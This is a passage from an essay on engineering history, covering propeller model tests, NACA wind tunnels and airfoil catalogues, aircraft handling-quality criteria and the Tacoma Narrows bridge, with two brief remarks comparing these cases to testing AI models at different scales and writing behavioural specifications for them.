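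The units in V/nD cancel, so its value is the same in feet as in metres. Quantities like this are called dimensionless, and the technique for finding them is dimensional analysis. It starts from the fact that the behaviour of a propeller can't depend on anyone's choice of units. The thrust T must therefore equal some combination of the other quantities that has the units of a force, multiplied by a plain number. If ρ is the density of the air, ρn²D⁴ has the right units, since

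(kg/m³) × (1/s²) × m⁴ = kg·m/s²

which is a force. The same reasoning works for the power P that the engine supplies, and gives

T = C_T × ρn²D⁴

P = C_P × ρn³D⁵

For a given propeller shape, C_T and C_P depend only on the advance ratio if other influences are small. Dimensional analysis can't supply their values, so Durand and Lesley measured them.

The efficiency of a propeller is the useful power, which is thrust times speed, divided by the power that goes in. Putting in the two expressions above and cancelling gives

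efficiency = TV / P = (C_T / C_P) × (V / nD)

A single chart with the advance ratio along the bottom could therefore describe a propeller of one shape at any size and speed.

Durand worked through the case of the eight-foot propeller, assuming that it had the shape of his model No. 1 and was flying at 3,000 feet. His 1917 charts used slightly different coefficients. Converted to the ones above, his readings at an advance ratio of 0.66 are 0.0960 for thrust and 0.0854 for power. The propeller would pull with a force of 347 pounds and need about 90 horsepower, and its efficiency would be

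(0.0960 / 0.0854) × 0.66 = 0.742

Designers more often had the reverse problem. They knew the engine's power and turning rate and the aircraft's speed and altitude, and needed to find the propeller's diameter. Durand drew a second set of charts for them on logarithmic scales, which turn multiplication into adding lengths. The designer found the point for the speed and power, drew one line for the air density and another for the turning rate, then drew a third until it met the curve. The length of the third line gave the diameter. By repeating this on the charts for other propeller shapes, the designer could find which was most efficient.

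This comes close to replacing a theory with tests. The existing theory of propellers treated each slice of the blade as a small wing and added up the forces on the slices. In *Comparison of model propeller tests with airfoil theory*, Durand and Lesley compared this theory with their measurements and called the state of the corrections it needed "far from satisfactory". Designers who used the charts didn't need those corrections. Painter says that aircraft engineers used the data for many years, and that it had even more impact after the 1930s, when it became possible to change a propeller's pitch in flight.

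### What Durand left out

The charts depended on an assumption, and Durand was unusually open about it. He listed fifteen things that might affect a propeller's thrust, including its shape and speed, the finish of the blades, the stiffness of the wood, the viscosity (stickiness) of the air, the speed of sound and the turbulence of the wind. He used dimensional analysis to work out what would have to be equal for a model to behave exactly like the original.

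He found that no smaller model could meet all the conditions. For viscosity to have the same effect, the diameter times the speed must be the same for the model as for the full-size propeller, so a three-foot model of an eight-foot propeller flying at 72 miles an hour needs a wind of 192 miles an hour. But for the compression of the air to have the same effect, the wind must be 72 miles an hour.

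Durand had to leave some variables out. He dropped viscosity first, because he thought the flow around a propeller was so turbulent that the error would be negligible. He then argued that the compression of the air and the bending of the blades were often small enough to ignore, which left only the advance ratio. He acknowledged that he hadn't proved this, and wrote that the rule would have to rest on "actual experience".

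He already had a little experience with four propellers of the same shape, from 30 to 48 inches across, which had given almost the same coefficients at the same advance ratio. But the largest was only 1.6 times the size of the smallest, and none had been tested outside the laboratory.

In 1924 Lesley tested five full-sized propellers on a Vought VE-7 biplane at the NACA's Langley laboratory in Virginia, while Durand tested models of them at Stanford. Durand and Lesley (1926), in *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight*, explain that they had to find the thrust indirectly. The pilot first glided with the propeller turning just fast enough to produce almost no thrust, and the steepness of the glide showed how much drag the aircraft had. In powered flight, the thrust had to equal the drag plus, in a climb, the part of the aircraft's weight pulling it back. They estimated the power from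 ground tests of the engine.

In flight, the propellers produced 6 to 10% more thrust and absorbed 6 to 10% more power than predicted from the model tests. Efficiency depends on the ratio of thrust to power, so the errors largely cancelled and the predicted efficiencies were close. The flight measurements were rough, because the engine lost about 3.5% of its power during the programme and an error of half a degree in the angle of flight could change the thrust by as much as 4%. Even so, Durand and Lesley thought the difference was too consistent to be an accident, although a few later model tests came closer to the flight results. A designer can tolerate this error because it is modest, usually in the same direction, and of known size.

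### Thick air for small wings

Wings were a harder case, because nobody could safely ignore viscosity. The drag of a wing, and the angle at which it stalls, depend on friction in Prandtl's boundary layer. On a small model, air behaves as if it were stickier than it is on a full-sized wing. The Reynolds number is a measure of this:

ρVl / μ

Here ρ is the density of the air, V its speed, μ its viscosity and l a length. For a wing, l is the chord, the distance from the front edge to the back edge. The lower the Reynolds number, the more viscosity matters. Two wings with the same shape and Reynolds number should have the same pattern of flow around them, if nothing else differs.

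A wing with a 5-foot chord, flying at 100 miles an hour near the ground, has a Reynolds number of about 4.7 million. For a one-twentieth-scale model in wind of the same speed, the Reynolds number is about 234,000. The Wright brothers tested small models in ordinary air, as did nearly everyone after them. In *A New Method of Testing in Wind Tunnels*, Margoulis (1921) put the Reynolds numbers of wind tunnels at 15 to 25 times lower than those of aircraft in flight.

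Making the wind twenty times faster would not have helped, because air behaves quite differently at 2,000 miles an hour, which is far above the speed of sound. Max Munk, a former student of Prandtl's who worked for the NACA, proposed changing the air instead. *On a new type of wind tunnel* points out that compressing air raises its density but not its viscosity. At twenty times normal pressure, the small model's Reynolds number becomes

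20 × 234,000 = 4.68 million

which is the same as the full-sized wing's.

The NACA finished building Munk's variable-density tunnel at Langley in 1923. Jacobs and Abbott, in *The N.A.C.A. Variable-Density Wind Tunnel*, describe a later version inside a riveted steel tank. The tank and its contents weighed about 100 tons, and the compressors took about 70 minutes to raise the pressure inside to 20 atmospheres. The operators stayed outside, worked the balances with electric motors and read them through small windows.

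This tunnel also let engineers vary the Reynolds number by itself. Jacobs's *Characteristics of Propeller Sections Tested in the Variable Density Wind Tunnel* reports tests of six shapes at 1 atmosphere and again at 20, which raised the Reynolds number from about 170,000 to 3.7 million. Because the shapes were the same, any difference between the two sets of results had to come from scale or the tunnel.

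Langley was famous for its experiments, but its best-known instrument came from a theorist, Munk, who left before much of this happened. NASA's history of the laboratory, *Engineer in Charge*, recounts that its engineers found him autocratic and his papers too mathematical, and that he resigned in 1927 after they revolted.

### A catalogue of wings

The NACA used the tunnel to test wings systematically, as Durand and Lesley had tested propellers. The results first appeared in 1933, in Jacobs, Ward and Pinkerton's *The Characteristics of 78 Related Airfoil Sections*. An airfoil section is the shape exposed by slicing through a wing from front to back.

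Earlier laboratories had tested many sections, but mostly at low Reynolds numbers, so the best of them might not be the best at full size. Few of the sections tested at higher Reynolds numbers belonged to a systematic series, which made it hard to tell what had caused a difference between two of them. Jacobs and his colleagues started from two successful sections, one German and one American. When they straightened the sections and scaled them to the same thickness, the two were nearly alike. They wrote an equation for that common shape, then varied three things:

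- the thickness, from 6 to 25% of the chord
- the camber, or how much the section curves, from none to 6%
- the position of the greatest camber, from 20 to 70% of the way back

These values allow 133 combinations. The team tested 68 of them, plus ten more sections that varied in other ways. The models had a chord of 5 inches, and the tests at about 20 atmospheres gave a Reynolds number of roughly 3 million. That was in the range of a small, slow aircraft but well short of a large, fast one. A wing with a ten-foot chord flying at 200 miles an hour has a Reynolds number of nearly 19 million.

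Each section had a four-digit name that described its shape. The NACA 2415, for example, has a maximum camber of 2% of the chord, located four tenths of the way along it, and a maximum thickness of 15% of the chord. Designers could look up the lift and drag of a section they were considering, and see how much drag they would add by making the wing thicker to fit a stronger structure. *Engineer in Charge* calls the report "a designer's bible" and compares it to a catalogue of home furnishings. The DC-3 airliner and the B-17 bomber both used NACA sections.

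The catalogue had an error that matching the Reynolds number couldn't correct. The air in the variable-density tunnel was full of small eddies, partly because it had to turn in such a small space. Langley's chief physicist, Frederick Norton, had predicted unsteady flow in 1921, before the tunnel existed. In 1931 the laboratory finished a tunnel big enough for whole aircraft, with much smoother air. Tests there showed that drag rose with wing thickness much more slowly than the earlier results had suggested. A designer who trusted the catalogue might therefore have made the inner part of a wing thinner than it needed to be.

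Some of the engineers who ran the new tunnel said that results from the old one had little to do with flight. The old tunnel's defenders replied that it was still the cheapest way to compare many related shapes, since full-sized wings were too expensive and cumbersome. They were probably right, but a comparison of shapes is less useful when the error changes with the shape. Eastman Jacobs, who ran the old tunnel, devised a correction that he called the "effective Reynolds number", intended to show what the tunnel would have measured without turbulence, which had been on Durand's list of fifteen in 1917.

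### A wing that worked for the wrong reason

In 1937 an inventor named Davis tried to interest Consolidated Aircraft in a wing section that looked nothing like those in the NACA's catalogue. War on the Rocks reports that the company paid for a wind-tunnel test that September, and that the results were so good that people suspected a fluke or a calibration error. When a new tunnel opened in August 1938, testers compared the wing with a conventional one of similar size, and it again did better. Consolidated used it on the B-24 Liberator and built more than 19,000 of the bombers.

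Davis's shape worked for a different reason from the ones he had for choosing it. A boundary layer can be laminar, with air sliding along in smooth sheets, or turbulent, with air tumbling about. Smoke rising from a cigarette in a still room changes from laminar to turbulent partway up. A laminar layer causes much less friction. The software company DreeseCode, citing Vincenti's 1990 book, explains that Davis's section kept the layer laminar for longer, though he didn't know it.

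Consolidated had good evidence that the model had low drag, but nobody knew why, so nobody knew which features the factory had to reproduce. According to an article by the student society Euroavia Forlì-Bologna, production wings were much rougher than the wind tunnel models and lost almost all of the benefit. A student society is a weak source, but the claim fits earlier smoke tunnel work at Langley, where engineers concluded that rivet heads and other roughness, as well as the distribution of pressure over the wing, could turn a laminar layer turbulent.

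### A theory that picked the wrong wing

Vincenti had the opposite experience at the Ames laboratory, where tests contradicted a respectable theory. *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (Vincenti, 2001) illustrates this with two of the 19 wings that his team studied between 1946 and 1948.

Both wings were triangular when seen from above. From front to back, each sloped up to a straight ridge and down again. In January 1946 Allen Puckett of the California Institute of Technology had published calculations of the drag on such wings at supersonic speeds. He assumed that the wing disturbed the air only slightly and that the air had no friction. At these speeds, each point on a wing affects only the air inside a cone that trails behind it. Puckett calculated that the drag should drop to a low minimum if the ridge was far enough forward to be swept back more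 sharply than the edge of the cone.

Vincenti's team tested two wings at 1.53 times the speed of sound, one with its ridge 20% of the way back and one with its ridge halfway back. According to the theory, the wing with the forward ridge should have had less drag, but it had more.

The engineers had expected both measurements to be higher than Puckett's figures, because real air has friction. They suspected that friction had also reversed the order. To check, they calculated each wing's total drag twice, first with a fully laminar boundary layer and then with a fully turbulent one. The measured drag of the wing with the forward ridge was slightly above its turbulent figure, while the other wing's was about halfway between its two figures. These results suggested that the engineers were right, but they couldn't see where the air was turbulent.

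Vincenti then happened to find a British report by W. E. Gray in the laboratory's library. It described coating a wing with liquid and running the tunnel until part of the surface dried. A turbulent layer dries the surface faster than a laminar one, so the patches that stay wet show where the flow is laminar. Gray's method was for speeds well below that of sound, and the team at Ames needed about a month to adapt it. They sprayed the wings black, coated them with a mixture that was mostly glycerin, and ran the tunnel for up to 20 minutes. Then they dusted the wings with talcum powder and blew on them. The powder stuck where the surface was still wet.

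On the wing with the forward ridge, about a quarter of the surface had laminar flow. On the other, about three quarters did.

The explanation came partly from Puckett's calculations. Engineers knew from slower aircraft that a boundary layer tends to stay laminar where the pressure falls towards the back of a wing, and to become turbulent where the pressure rises. With the ridge far forward, most of the wing faced backwards, and the pressure rose over that part. The rising pressure reduced the drag in Puckett's theory, but it also made the boundary layer turbulent. The theory was therefore wrong about which wing was better, but the pressures it predicted agreed well with the pattern of wet and dry. Without the theory, the team would have known that one wing had more drag and more turbulence, but not why.

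Vincenti thought the results were useful mainly for showing where designers needed more research. The models had a span of only six inches, so the tests couldn't show how much laminar flow a full-sized wing would have, or which of the two would then have less drag.

### What the tests needed from theory

Designers could use Durand and Lesley's charts without a good theory of how air flows around a propeller, but they still needed a theory of when two propellers are alike. Dimensional analysis supplied a list of ratios that might have to match. Without it, the measurements would have applied only to the 48 sugar-pine models tested. It couldn't show which ratios mattered most, so engineers had to take measurements at more than one scale to learn that viscosity mattered little for propellers and a good deal for wings.

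Engineers could safely apply a model result to a full-sized aircraft if every ratio that mattered was the same for both, or if somebody had compared the two scales and knew roughly how large the error was. The propeller charts met the second condition after the flights of 1924. The Davis wing met neither, since tests of a polished model had not shown how a riveted wing would behave. Engineers who tested bridge models in wind tunnels also had to choose what to match.

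AI developers also test small models to decide how to build large ones. A scaling rule, similar to the advance ratio, lets them carry a learning rate from a small network to a wider one. Nobody has found an equivalent for honesty or obedience. A developer can count how often a small model misleads its users, but doesn't know what the small model and a larger one would need to have in common for the count to apply to both.

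## Can a vague aim become a measurable requirement? Pilots and aircraft handling

No instrument measures how well an aeroplane handles. When the US Army ordered an aeroplane from the Wright brothers in 1908, its one-page specification had one line on handling, which required the machine to be simple enough for an intelligent person to learn to fly it well in a reasonable time. Mitchell, Doman and colleagues suggest in *The Evolution, Revolution, and Challenges of Handling Qualities* (2003) that this was the first handling requirement, and consider it fortunate that nobody had to define "intelligent" or "reasonable". American engineers took more than thirty years to replace this requirement with numbers that an inspector could check.

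### How stable should an aeroplane be?

At first, designers didn't agree on what to aim for. An aeroplane is inherently stable if it returns to steady flight after a gust without the pilot's help. Many inventors were looking for automatic ways to achieve this, but the Wrights preferred "to depend entirely on intelligent control". Their early machines were unstable as a result, according to *Handling Qualities and Pilot Evaluation*, a 1984 lecture by Harper and Cooper, two specialists in aircraft handling. The brothers overcorrected most of the time, and many flights ended when the skids touched the sand at the bottom of an oscillation.

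By the late 1930s, opinion had reversed, and Walter Vincenti's professors taught him as a graduate student that a properly designed aeroplane should be inherently stable. He recalled in Invention & Technology's *How Did It Become Obvious That An Airplane Should Be Inherently Stable?* that everyone took this for granted. The need for it isn't obvious, because an aeroplane that strongly resists gusts may also resist the pilot's control inputs.

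Designers who accepted the principle still didn't know how much stability to provide. The mathematician G. H. Bryan had worked out in 1904 how a disturbed aeroplane moves. But Phillips, an engineer at the NACA's Langley laboratory, points out in *Flying and Handling Qualities of Airplanes* that such theory left out the pilot, and that pilots' opinions sometimes contradicted it. He says manufacturers altered each new aeroplane by trial and error until the test pilot was satisfied. This worked if the test pilot was skilled, but it didn't help anyone avoid the same faults in the next design.

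### Warner's list

In the 1930s Edward Warner, a consultant to the Douglas Aircraft Company, set out to write handling requirements for the DC-4, a large four-engined airliner. He asked airline pilots, engineers and researchers what they thought good handling was and how to test for it. Then he took the results to the NACA and asked for its help.

In *Preliminary Investigation of the Flying Qualities of Airplanes*, Hartley Soulé (1940) reports that the staff at Langley turned Warner's survey into a schedule of measurements they could make with instruments they had or could easily build. They tried it in the autumn of 1937 on a Stinson SR-8E, a single-engined, five-seat cabin monoplane. To measure the force on the rudder pedals, they used a gauge Bendix had developed for car brakes. They mounted it on the right pedal, so the pilot had to manoeuvre to the right whenever a test needed a rudder-force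 reading. They also filmed the dials of ordinary instruments to see whether people without the NACA's special recorders could do the tests, but the stopwatch's hands were too thin to show up on the film.

The first item on the schedule was the phugoid, a slow oscillation that theorists had long studied. The aeroplane noses down and gains speed, the extra speed makes it climb, and the climb slows it until the nose drops again. The schedule required each cycle to last at least 40 seconds and the swings to shrink to a fifth of their original size within four cycles. The Stinson's cycles were too short at all speeds up to 140 miles an hour.

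An inspector could therefore have failed the Stinson. But Soulé admitted that most of the numbers were unreliable, because nobody had enough data on what pilots found satisfactory, so it isn't clear that the aircraft should have failed. He and Warner had made the aim checkable before anyone knew whether these were the right things to check.

### Sixteen aeroplanes

The NACA needed to test many more aeroplanes. By 1941 it had fully tested sixteen of various types, most of them from the Army, according to Robert Gilruth's *Requirements for Satisfactory Flying Qualities of Airplanes*. Gilruth's team fitted each aeroplane with instruments that recorded its motion, the positions of its controls and the force the pilot used on them. A test pilot then flew it through a set series of manoeuvres. The engineers compared the records with pilots' opinions, looking for measurements that separated the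 aeroplanes pilots liked from those they didn't.

One such measurement was the pull on the control stick. Pulling the stick back moves the elevator, a hinged surface on the tail, and the aeroplane pitches up into a climb or a tighter turn. The wings then produce more lift. In a 3 g turn, their lift is three times the aeroplane's weight, and the pilot feels three times as heavy. Pilots considered a fighter heavy to control if each extra g took more than 6 pounds of pull, so Gilruth set the upper limit for light types at 6 pounds per g. For transports and heavy bombers, which manoeuvre less, the limit was 50 pounds per g.

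A stick can also be too light. If a slight pull takes the aeroplane to its structural limit, the pilot may break it by accident. Gilruth therefore required a steady pull of at least 30 pounds to reach the limit in any aeroplane. A fighter built for 9 g is already at 1 g in level flight, so the pilot has to add 8, and the lightest acceptable stick is

30 / (9 − 1) = 3.75 pounds per g

which Gilruth rounds to 4. The designer of this fighter could aim for anything between about 4 and 6. "Neither too heavy nor too light" had become a range that anyone with a force gauge could check. For an airliner with a limit of 3 g, the same rule gives a minimum of 15 pounds per g.

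Pilots also cared how quickly an aeroplane rolled, but a rate that suits a bomber is far too slow for a fighter. Using data from about twenty aeroplanes, Gilruth and a colleague found that pilots' judgements depended on the ratio

pb / 2V

where p is the greatest rate of roll in radians per second (a radian is about 57 degrees), b is the wingspan and V is the speed. A wingtip is half a span from the middle of the aeroplane, so it moves up or down at a speed of pb/2 while the aeroplane moves forward at V. The ratio is therefore the steepness of the corkscrew path that the tip follows through the air. Pilots always found an aeroplane unsatisfactory if the ratio was below 0.07, so Gilruth made that the minimum.

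At 200 miles an hour, or 293 feet per second, a fighter with a 40-foot span has to be able to roll at

0.07 × 2 × 293 / 40 = 1.03 radians per second

or 59 degrees per second. A bomber with a 100-foot span needs only about 24. Like a propeller's advance ratio, pb/2V has no units, so one number can serve for aircraft of very different sizes. Dimensional analysis might have suggested the ratio, but the figure of 0.07 had to come from pilots.

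Rolling an aeroplane also tends to make it slip sideways, and Gilruth allowed up to 20 degrees of slip in a low-speed test. He found this "surprisingly high", but accepted it because so many satisfactory aeroplanes slipped nearly that much. Other limits were based on pilots' strength. For example, landing should require no more than 80% of the force a pilot could apply with one hand.

Gilruth stated a few requirements in words rather than numbers. For example, when an aeroplane was about to stall, losing much of its wings' lift, the pilot had to get an unmistakable warning, such as shaking or a marked increase in the pull on the stick. Gilruth asked only for what designers of the time could achieve, and expected to revise the requirements as they learned more.

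The US Army and Navy soon issued specifications in a similar form. Phillips reports that the NACA's tests eventually covered about 75 aeroplanes, from light planes to the largest bombers.

### The oscillation that pilots didn't notice

Gilruth set no requirement for the phugoid oscillation, the first item on Soulé's schedule. In 1936 Soulé had compared the phugoids of eight aeroplanes with pilots' observations. Gilruth concluded from those tests and later ones that the oscillation did not correlate with pilots' ability to fly an aeroplane efficiently.

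Soulé's tables, which Harper and Cooper reprint, put the Douglas O-2H in the bottom group for both the length and the damping of its oscillation, yet pilots gave it the top grade for "stiffness", their word for an aeroplane's tendency to return to steady flight. The Fairchild 22 was in the top group on both measurements, and pilots gave it the lowest grade. Two aeroplanes don't prove much, but they show that the calculated motion could differ greatly from what a pilot felt as stability.

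The phugoid is so slow that pilots correct it during ordinary flying, often without noticing. Phillips published a flight record in which a pilot stopped it quickly with a tiny control movement. He thought the demonstration was necessary because engineers had put so much effort into calculating this motion that many were reluctant to discount it.

Bryan's theory correctly described the phugoid of an aeroplane whose pilot was doing nothing. It also predicted a much faster oscillation, which Gilruth did regulate. He required it to disappear within one cycle after the pilot moved the elevator and let go. Phillips warns that with a badly designed elevator, this oscillation can come close to breaking the aeroplane within a second or two. Tests with pilots showed which of the motions predicted by theory needed a limit.

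Gilruth also left out spiral stability. Most aeroplanes, if left alone, slowly drop a wing and wind into a descending turn. Leaving this out was reasonable for pilots who could see the horizon, because the pilots in his tests flew just as well without protection against it, and designing the tendency out would have made other requirements harder to meet. It was much less reasonable for pilots who couldn't see the horizon, and some who couldn't fly by instruments have died in such spirals after entering cloud.

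### A number for an opinion

New kinds of aeroplane kept making demands on pilots that no existing requirement covered, so engineers still had to ask pilots what they thought. They could do this more systematically from the late 1940s, after engineers at the NACA's Ames laboratory modified a Grumman F6F fighter so that some of its responses could be changed during flight. A pilot could then judge several sets of responses in the same aircraft.

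Cooper and Harper (1969) explain in *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities* that pilots can fly very different aeroplanes about equally well by working harder in the bad ones, so measuring how accurately they fly can miss differences in handling. For example, two pilots may land on the same spot while one of them has no attention left for the radio. Instruments could record some of the physical effort, but not the mental effort.

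Research groups had been inventing their own rating scales, and the wording caused problems. One scale used "fair" and "bad" for two grades each. Cooper's first scale, from 1957, described the worst grade as "unprintable". Some words also had different connotations in the United States, England and France.

On the Cooper-Harper scale of 1969, a rating of 1 is excellent and 10 is the worst. Pilots don't start by choosing a number. They answer up to three questions about a stated task:

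1. Is the aeroplane controllable? If not, the rating is 10.
2. Can the pilot achieve adequate performance with a tolerable workload? If not, it is 7, 8 or 9.
3. Is the aeroplane satisfactory without improvement? If not, it is 4, 5 or 6. If so, it is 1, 2 or 3.

Short descriptions separate the ratings within each group, mostly according to how much the pilot has to compensate for the aeroplane's faults.

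Suppose a pilot must land at a particular spot. Before the tests, the pilots and engineers agree on a small rectangle around the spot for desired performance and a larger one for adequate performance. If the pilot can land in the larger rectangle, but only with extensive effort, the answers are yes, yes and no, and the rating is 6. If the pilot can land in the smaller rectangle with moderate effort, but still thinks the aeroplane needs improvement, the rating is 4. If the pilot can't reliably land in the larger rectangle with the greatest tolerable effort, but is in no danger of losing control, the rating is 7. The real standards would also cover speed, rate of descent and the steadiness of the approach.

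Every answer depends on the task. If an aeroplane oscillates out of control in simulated combat, its rating for combat is 10, even if the oscillation ends as soon as the pilot stops chasing the target.

The ratings only give an order. A 4 is better than a 5, but nobody has shown that the gap between them equals the gap between a 6 and a 7, so an average of several ratings can mislead. Cooper and Harper warned engineers not to rely entirely on arithmetic. They also wanted pilots to explain their ratings, because a designer can't tell from a 6 alone what to fix.

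### When pilots disagree

Cooper and Harper usually traced large disagreements between pilots to poor preparation, such as pilots having different ideas of what they were rating, instead of settling them by averaging or voting. In one programme, an airline pilot rated some aircraft 5 or 6 for the approach to landing, which on the scale is good enough for use. He later said his airline wouldn't accept anything worse than 4½. He had based his ratings on whether a pilot could do the job, and the 4½ limit on what an airline would be willing to buy.

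In their later lecture, Harper and Cooper recommend letting pilots try a range of good and bad handling before the tests begin, because pilots who have flown only one or two types may blame themselves for an aircraft's faults. During the tests, pilots shouldn't know the engineering values of the version they are flying, and they shouldn't hear one another's verdicts until they have finished. The engineers should also present some versions twice under different labels. If a pilot's ratings of the same version vary by a full point or more, the engineers should look for something they failed to control.

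The risk in this approach is that engineers who blame every disagreement on a faulty experiment could keep adjusting it until the pilots agree. The hidden repeats would expose an inconsistent pilot, but not a bias that all the pilots shared. Harper and Cooper also warn about pilots who favour a particular design or who hide their difficulties because they are competing for a mission.

Flying the real aircraft is a better check. By the 1980s, engineers had used modified aeroplanes to imitate many new designs before those designs first flew. According to Harper and Cooper, test pilots repeatedly found that the real aircraft handled much like the imitation. This is the inventors' own account of their field, but they also describe some serious failures.

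### Aircraft that outran the criteria

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to a computer, which works out how to move the control surfaces. This lets designers give the aircraft responses that no earlier aeroplane had, and the old measurements may not describe them well. The computing also adds a delay. A pilot may not notice a delay of 0.15 seconds in vigorous manoeuvres, but when the same pilot tries to hold the nose on a target, the response comes late, the pilot overcorrects, and the aircraft starts to swing back and forth.

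Pilots' own corrections caused serious oscillations in aircraft including the YF-16 and YF-17 fighters and the Space Shuttle. Harper and Cooper say that neither analysis nor ground simulators had predicted them. They blame excessive delays, poor simulations and handling criteria that hadn't kept up with the new control systems.

Specialists revised the requirements in response. The 1980 US military specification limited delay, allowing at most a tenth of a second for the best level of handling. Designers also had to find a simple, conventional response that closely matched the new aircraft's and apply the old requirements to it. This kept decades of data in use, but only for aircraft with a reasonable conventional match.

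Other researchers looked for criteria that would work with any kind of response. Mitchell and colleagues describe one set whose limits came from fighter-like aircraft and applied only to them. Large aircraft such as the B-1 bomber and the C-17 transport couldn't meet those limits, but the criteria still showed correctly whether a change had improved their handling.

Helicopter specifications had similar problems. During the 1970s and 1980s, the US Army and Navy still relied on one from 1961. Two reviews found cases in which a helicopter met a requirement but handled badly, or failed one but handled acceptably. When the Army replaced the specification, it kept numerical requirements but added a set of flying tasks based on the helicopters' real work. Each task had a defined course and performance standards, and pilots rated the helicopter on the Cooper-Harper scale. Mitchell and colleagues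 expect that written criteria will never be complete, so they think pilots must make the final judgment on a prototype.

In the 1990s, as part of a procurement reform, the US military reduced its main handling specification for aeroplanes to a guidance handbook. Mitchell and colleagues, several of whom worked for the military, criticised this change in 2003. They thought managers had come to believe handling was no longer an issue, and wrote that "this impression is wrong". Handling specialists could be expected to say so, but the fly-by-wire oscillations support their view, since advanced controls had created new problems while solving others.

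### What made the numbers possible

Gilruth could settle on 0.07 only because pilots mostly agreed about which aeroplanes they liked. Harper and Cooper think that selection and training make pilots similar enough for engineers to design one aircraft for all of them. Engineers only had to record which aeroplanes good pilots liked, which was much easier than writing down how a good pilot flies.

The tasks also had to be repeatable. When every pilot makes a steady turn at a stated speed, an engineer can compare the pull on the stick in different aeroplanes and be fairly sure that the pilots are judging the same thing.

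Variety among the aeroplanes was just as important. The Navy and the NACA also tried something closer to Durand and Lesley's work on propellers, fitting one aeroplane, the Brewster XSBA-1, with a series of different tails. Phillips worked on the project, and in his memoir, *Journey in Aeronautical Research*, he calls it an excellent example of a study unsuited to flight research. Each tail took a long time to build and fit, thorough tests would have taken a lifetime, and the results might not have applied to any other design. He thought Gilruth's tests of many existing aeroplanes were much more useful. A measurement that matched pilots' opinions of sixteen different aeroplanes would probably match their opinions of a seventeenth, provided the new one wasn't too unlike the others.

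Anyone writing a behavioural specification for an AI model would need something comparable, including expert judges who broadly agree about what good behaviour is.

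## What happens outside the tested range? The Tacoma Narrows bridge

The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which crossed part of Puget Sound in Washington State, opened in July 1940. According to the engineering magazine STRUCTURE, its designers meant it to withstand winds of 120 miles an hour. It broke up that November in a 42-mile-an-hour wind. Leon Moisseiff, who led the design, was one of the most respected bridge engineers in the United States, and the theory he used was correct for the loads it covered.

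### Why a longer bridge seemed to need less stiffness

The roadway of a suspension bridge hangs from cables that pass over towers. A cable changes shape under a load, as a washing line does under a wet coat, so nineteenth-century engineers learned to run deep trusses (frames of crisscrossed beams) along the roadway to spread the load.

The older way of calculating a truss ignored how the cables move under traffic. The Austrian engineer Josef Melan included that movement in his deflection theory. STRUCTURE's *Galloping Gertie, Part 1* (2022) explains that the theory treats the deck and cables as carrying the traffic together, and that the longer and heavier the bridge, the less it needs a truss. This is because a heavy deck pulls its cables tight, and a tight cable is hard to push out of shape.

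Suppose traffic pushes one half of the span down, so that the other half rises. The resistance of the truss, as a fraction of the resistance of the cables, is

EI(2π/L)² / H

where EI is the truss's stiffness in bending, L is the span and H is the total horizontal pull in the cables. Song, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Vertical and torsional vibrations before the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, list the values they used to simulate the bridge, and these give a fraction of about 0.015. The girders that Moisseiff used instead of trusses therefore provided only 1.5% as much resistance as the cables. Making them ten times as stiff would have raised this to 15%, at the cost of a lot more steel.

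Moisseiff also made the cables flatter, which tightens them. If each foot of the bridge weighs w and the cables sag by a distance s, the pull is

H = wL² / 8s

For his span of 2,800 feet and sag of 232 feet, that is 4,224 times the weight of one foot of bridge. An earlier design by the state's engineer, Clark Eldridge, had a shorter span and more sag, which gives 3,250.

In 1933 Moisseiff and Frederick Lienhard extended the theory to steady winds from the side. When the wind pushes the deck sideways, the hangers slant and pull it back. *Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, a history by the commercial firm Bridge Masters, reports that they concluded the cables could take up to half of the wind's push and pass it to the towers and anchorages. The deck therefore seemed to need less strength to resist wind as well as traffic.

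### Eight feet instead of twenty-five

Eldridge's design had trusses 25 feet deep and an estimated cost of $11 million, which federal officials thought was too expensive. Moisseiff replaced the trusses with solid steel girders 8 feet deep, and the government financed the bridge for $6.4 million.

| Bridge | Main span (feet) | Depth of truss or girder (feet) | Depth as a fraction of span |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
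| Williamsburg, 1903 | 1,600 | 40 | 1/40 |
| Eldridge's design for Tacoma | 2,600 | 25 | 1/104 |
| Golden Gate, 1937 | 4,200 | 25 | 1/168 |
| Bronx-Whitestone, 1939 | 2,300 | 11 | 1/209 |
| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | 2,800 | 8 | 1/350 |

The bridge was also unusually narrow, with 39 feet between its cables. Three engineers reviewed the design in August 1938. They hadn't had time to check the stresses but had "full confidence in Mr. Moisseiff", and they thought the span could safely be longer. Another reviewer recommended a wider bridge, though he also deferred to Moisseiff on the structure.

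The three reviewers relied on reputation, but they also argued that traffic could do little to disturb the cables, because about six sevenths of the pull in them would come from the bridge's own weight. They pointed to the George Washington Bridge in New York, which had opened in 1931 with no stiffening truss. But their ratio compares a bridge's weight with the weight of its traffic. Tacoma's bridge had only two lanes, so it could have a high ratio and still be light. The Golden Gate's centre span was about three and a half times as heavy. To assess the effect of wind, the reviewers needed to compare the bridge's weight with the force of the air, but they discussed wind only as a steady sideways push. They also didn't list what their analysis left out, as William Durand had done for his propeller charts.

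Wind had destroyed suspension bridges before. *Torsional instability in suspension bridges* (Arioli and Gazzola, 2015) lists the Brighton Chain Pier in 1836 and the Wheeling bridge in 1854 among those that twisted before they collapsed. John Roebling designed the Brooklyn Bridge of 1883 to be stable in wind. But no major suspension bridge had fallen since 1889. *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, a history by the Washington State Department of Transportation (WSDOT), says that leading designers of the 1930s blamed the old failures on heavy traffic and poor workmanship. Four months after the Tacoma collapse, J. K. Finch of Columbia University reviewed a century of such failures and wrote that the bridge's movements were not new and "had simply been forgotten".

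Deep trusses had been protecting bridges from wind, but most designers thought they were there for traffic. Deflection theory correctly showed that a long bridge could carry its traffic without them, so designers who had forgotten about the wind had a reason to remove them. Without the theory, it is hard to imagine anyone using girders only 8 feet deep.

### Four months of galloping

The deck began to move up and down in the wind while workers were still building it. After the bridge opened, drivers saw cars ahead of them disappear behind the waves in the road, and people called the bridge Galloping Gertie. Its behaviour was hard to predict. Observers once recorded waves of 48 inches in a wind of only 3 or 4 miles an hour, yet at other times the deck stayed still in winds of up to 35.

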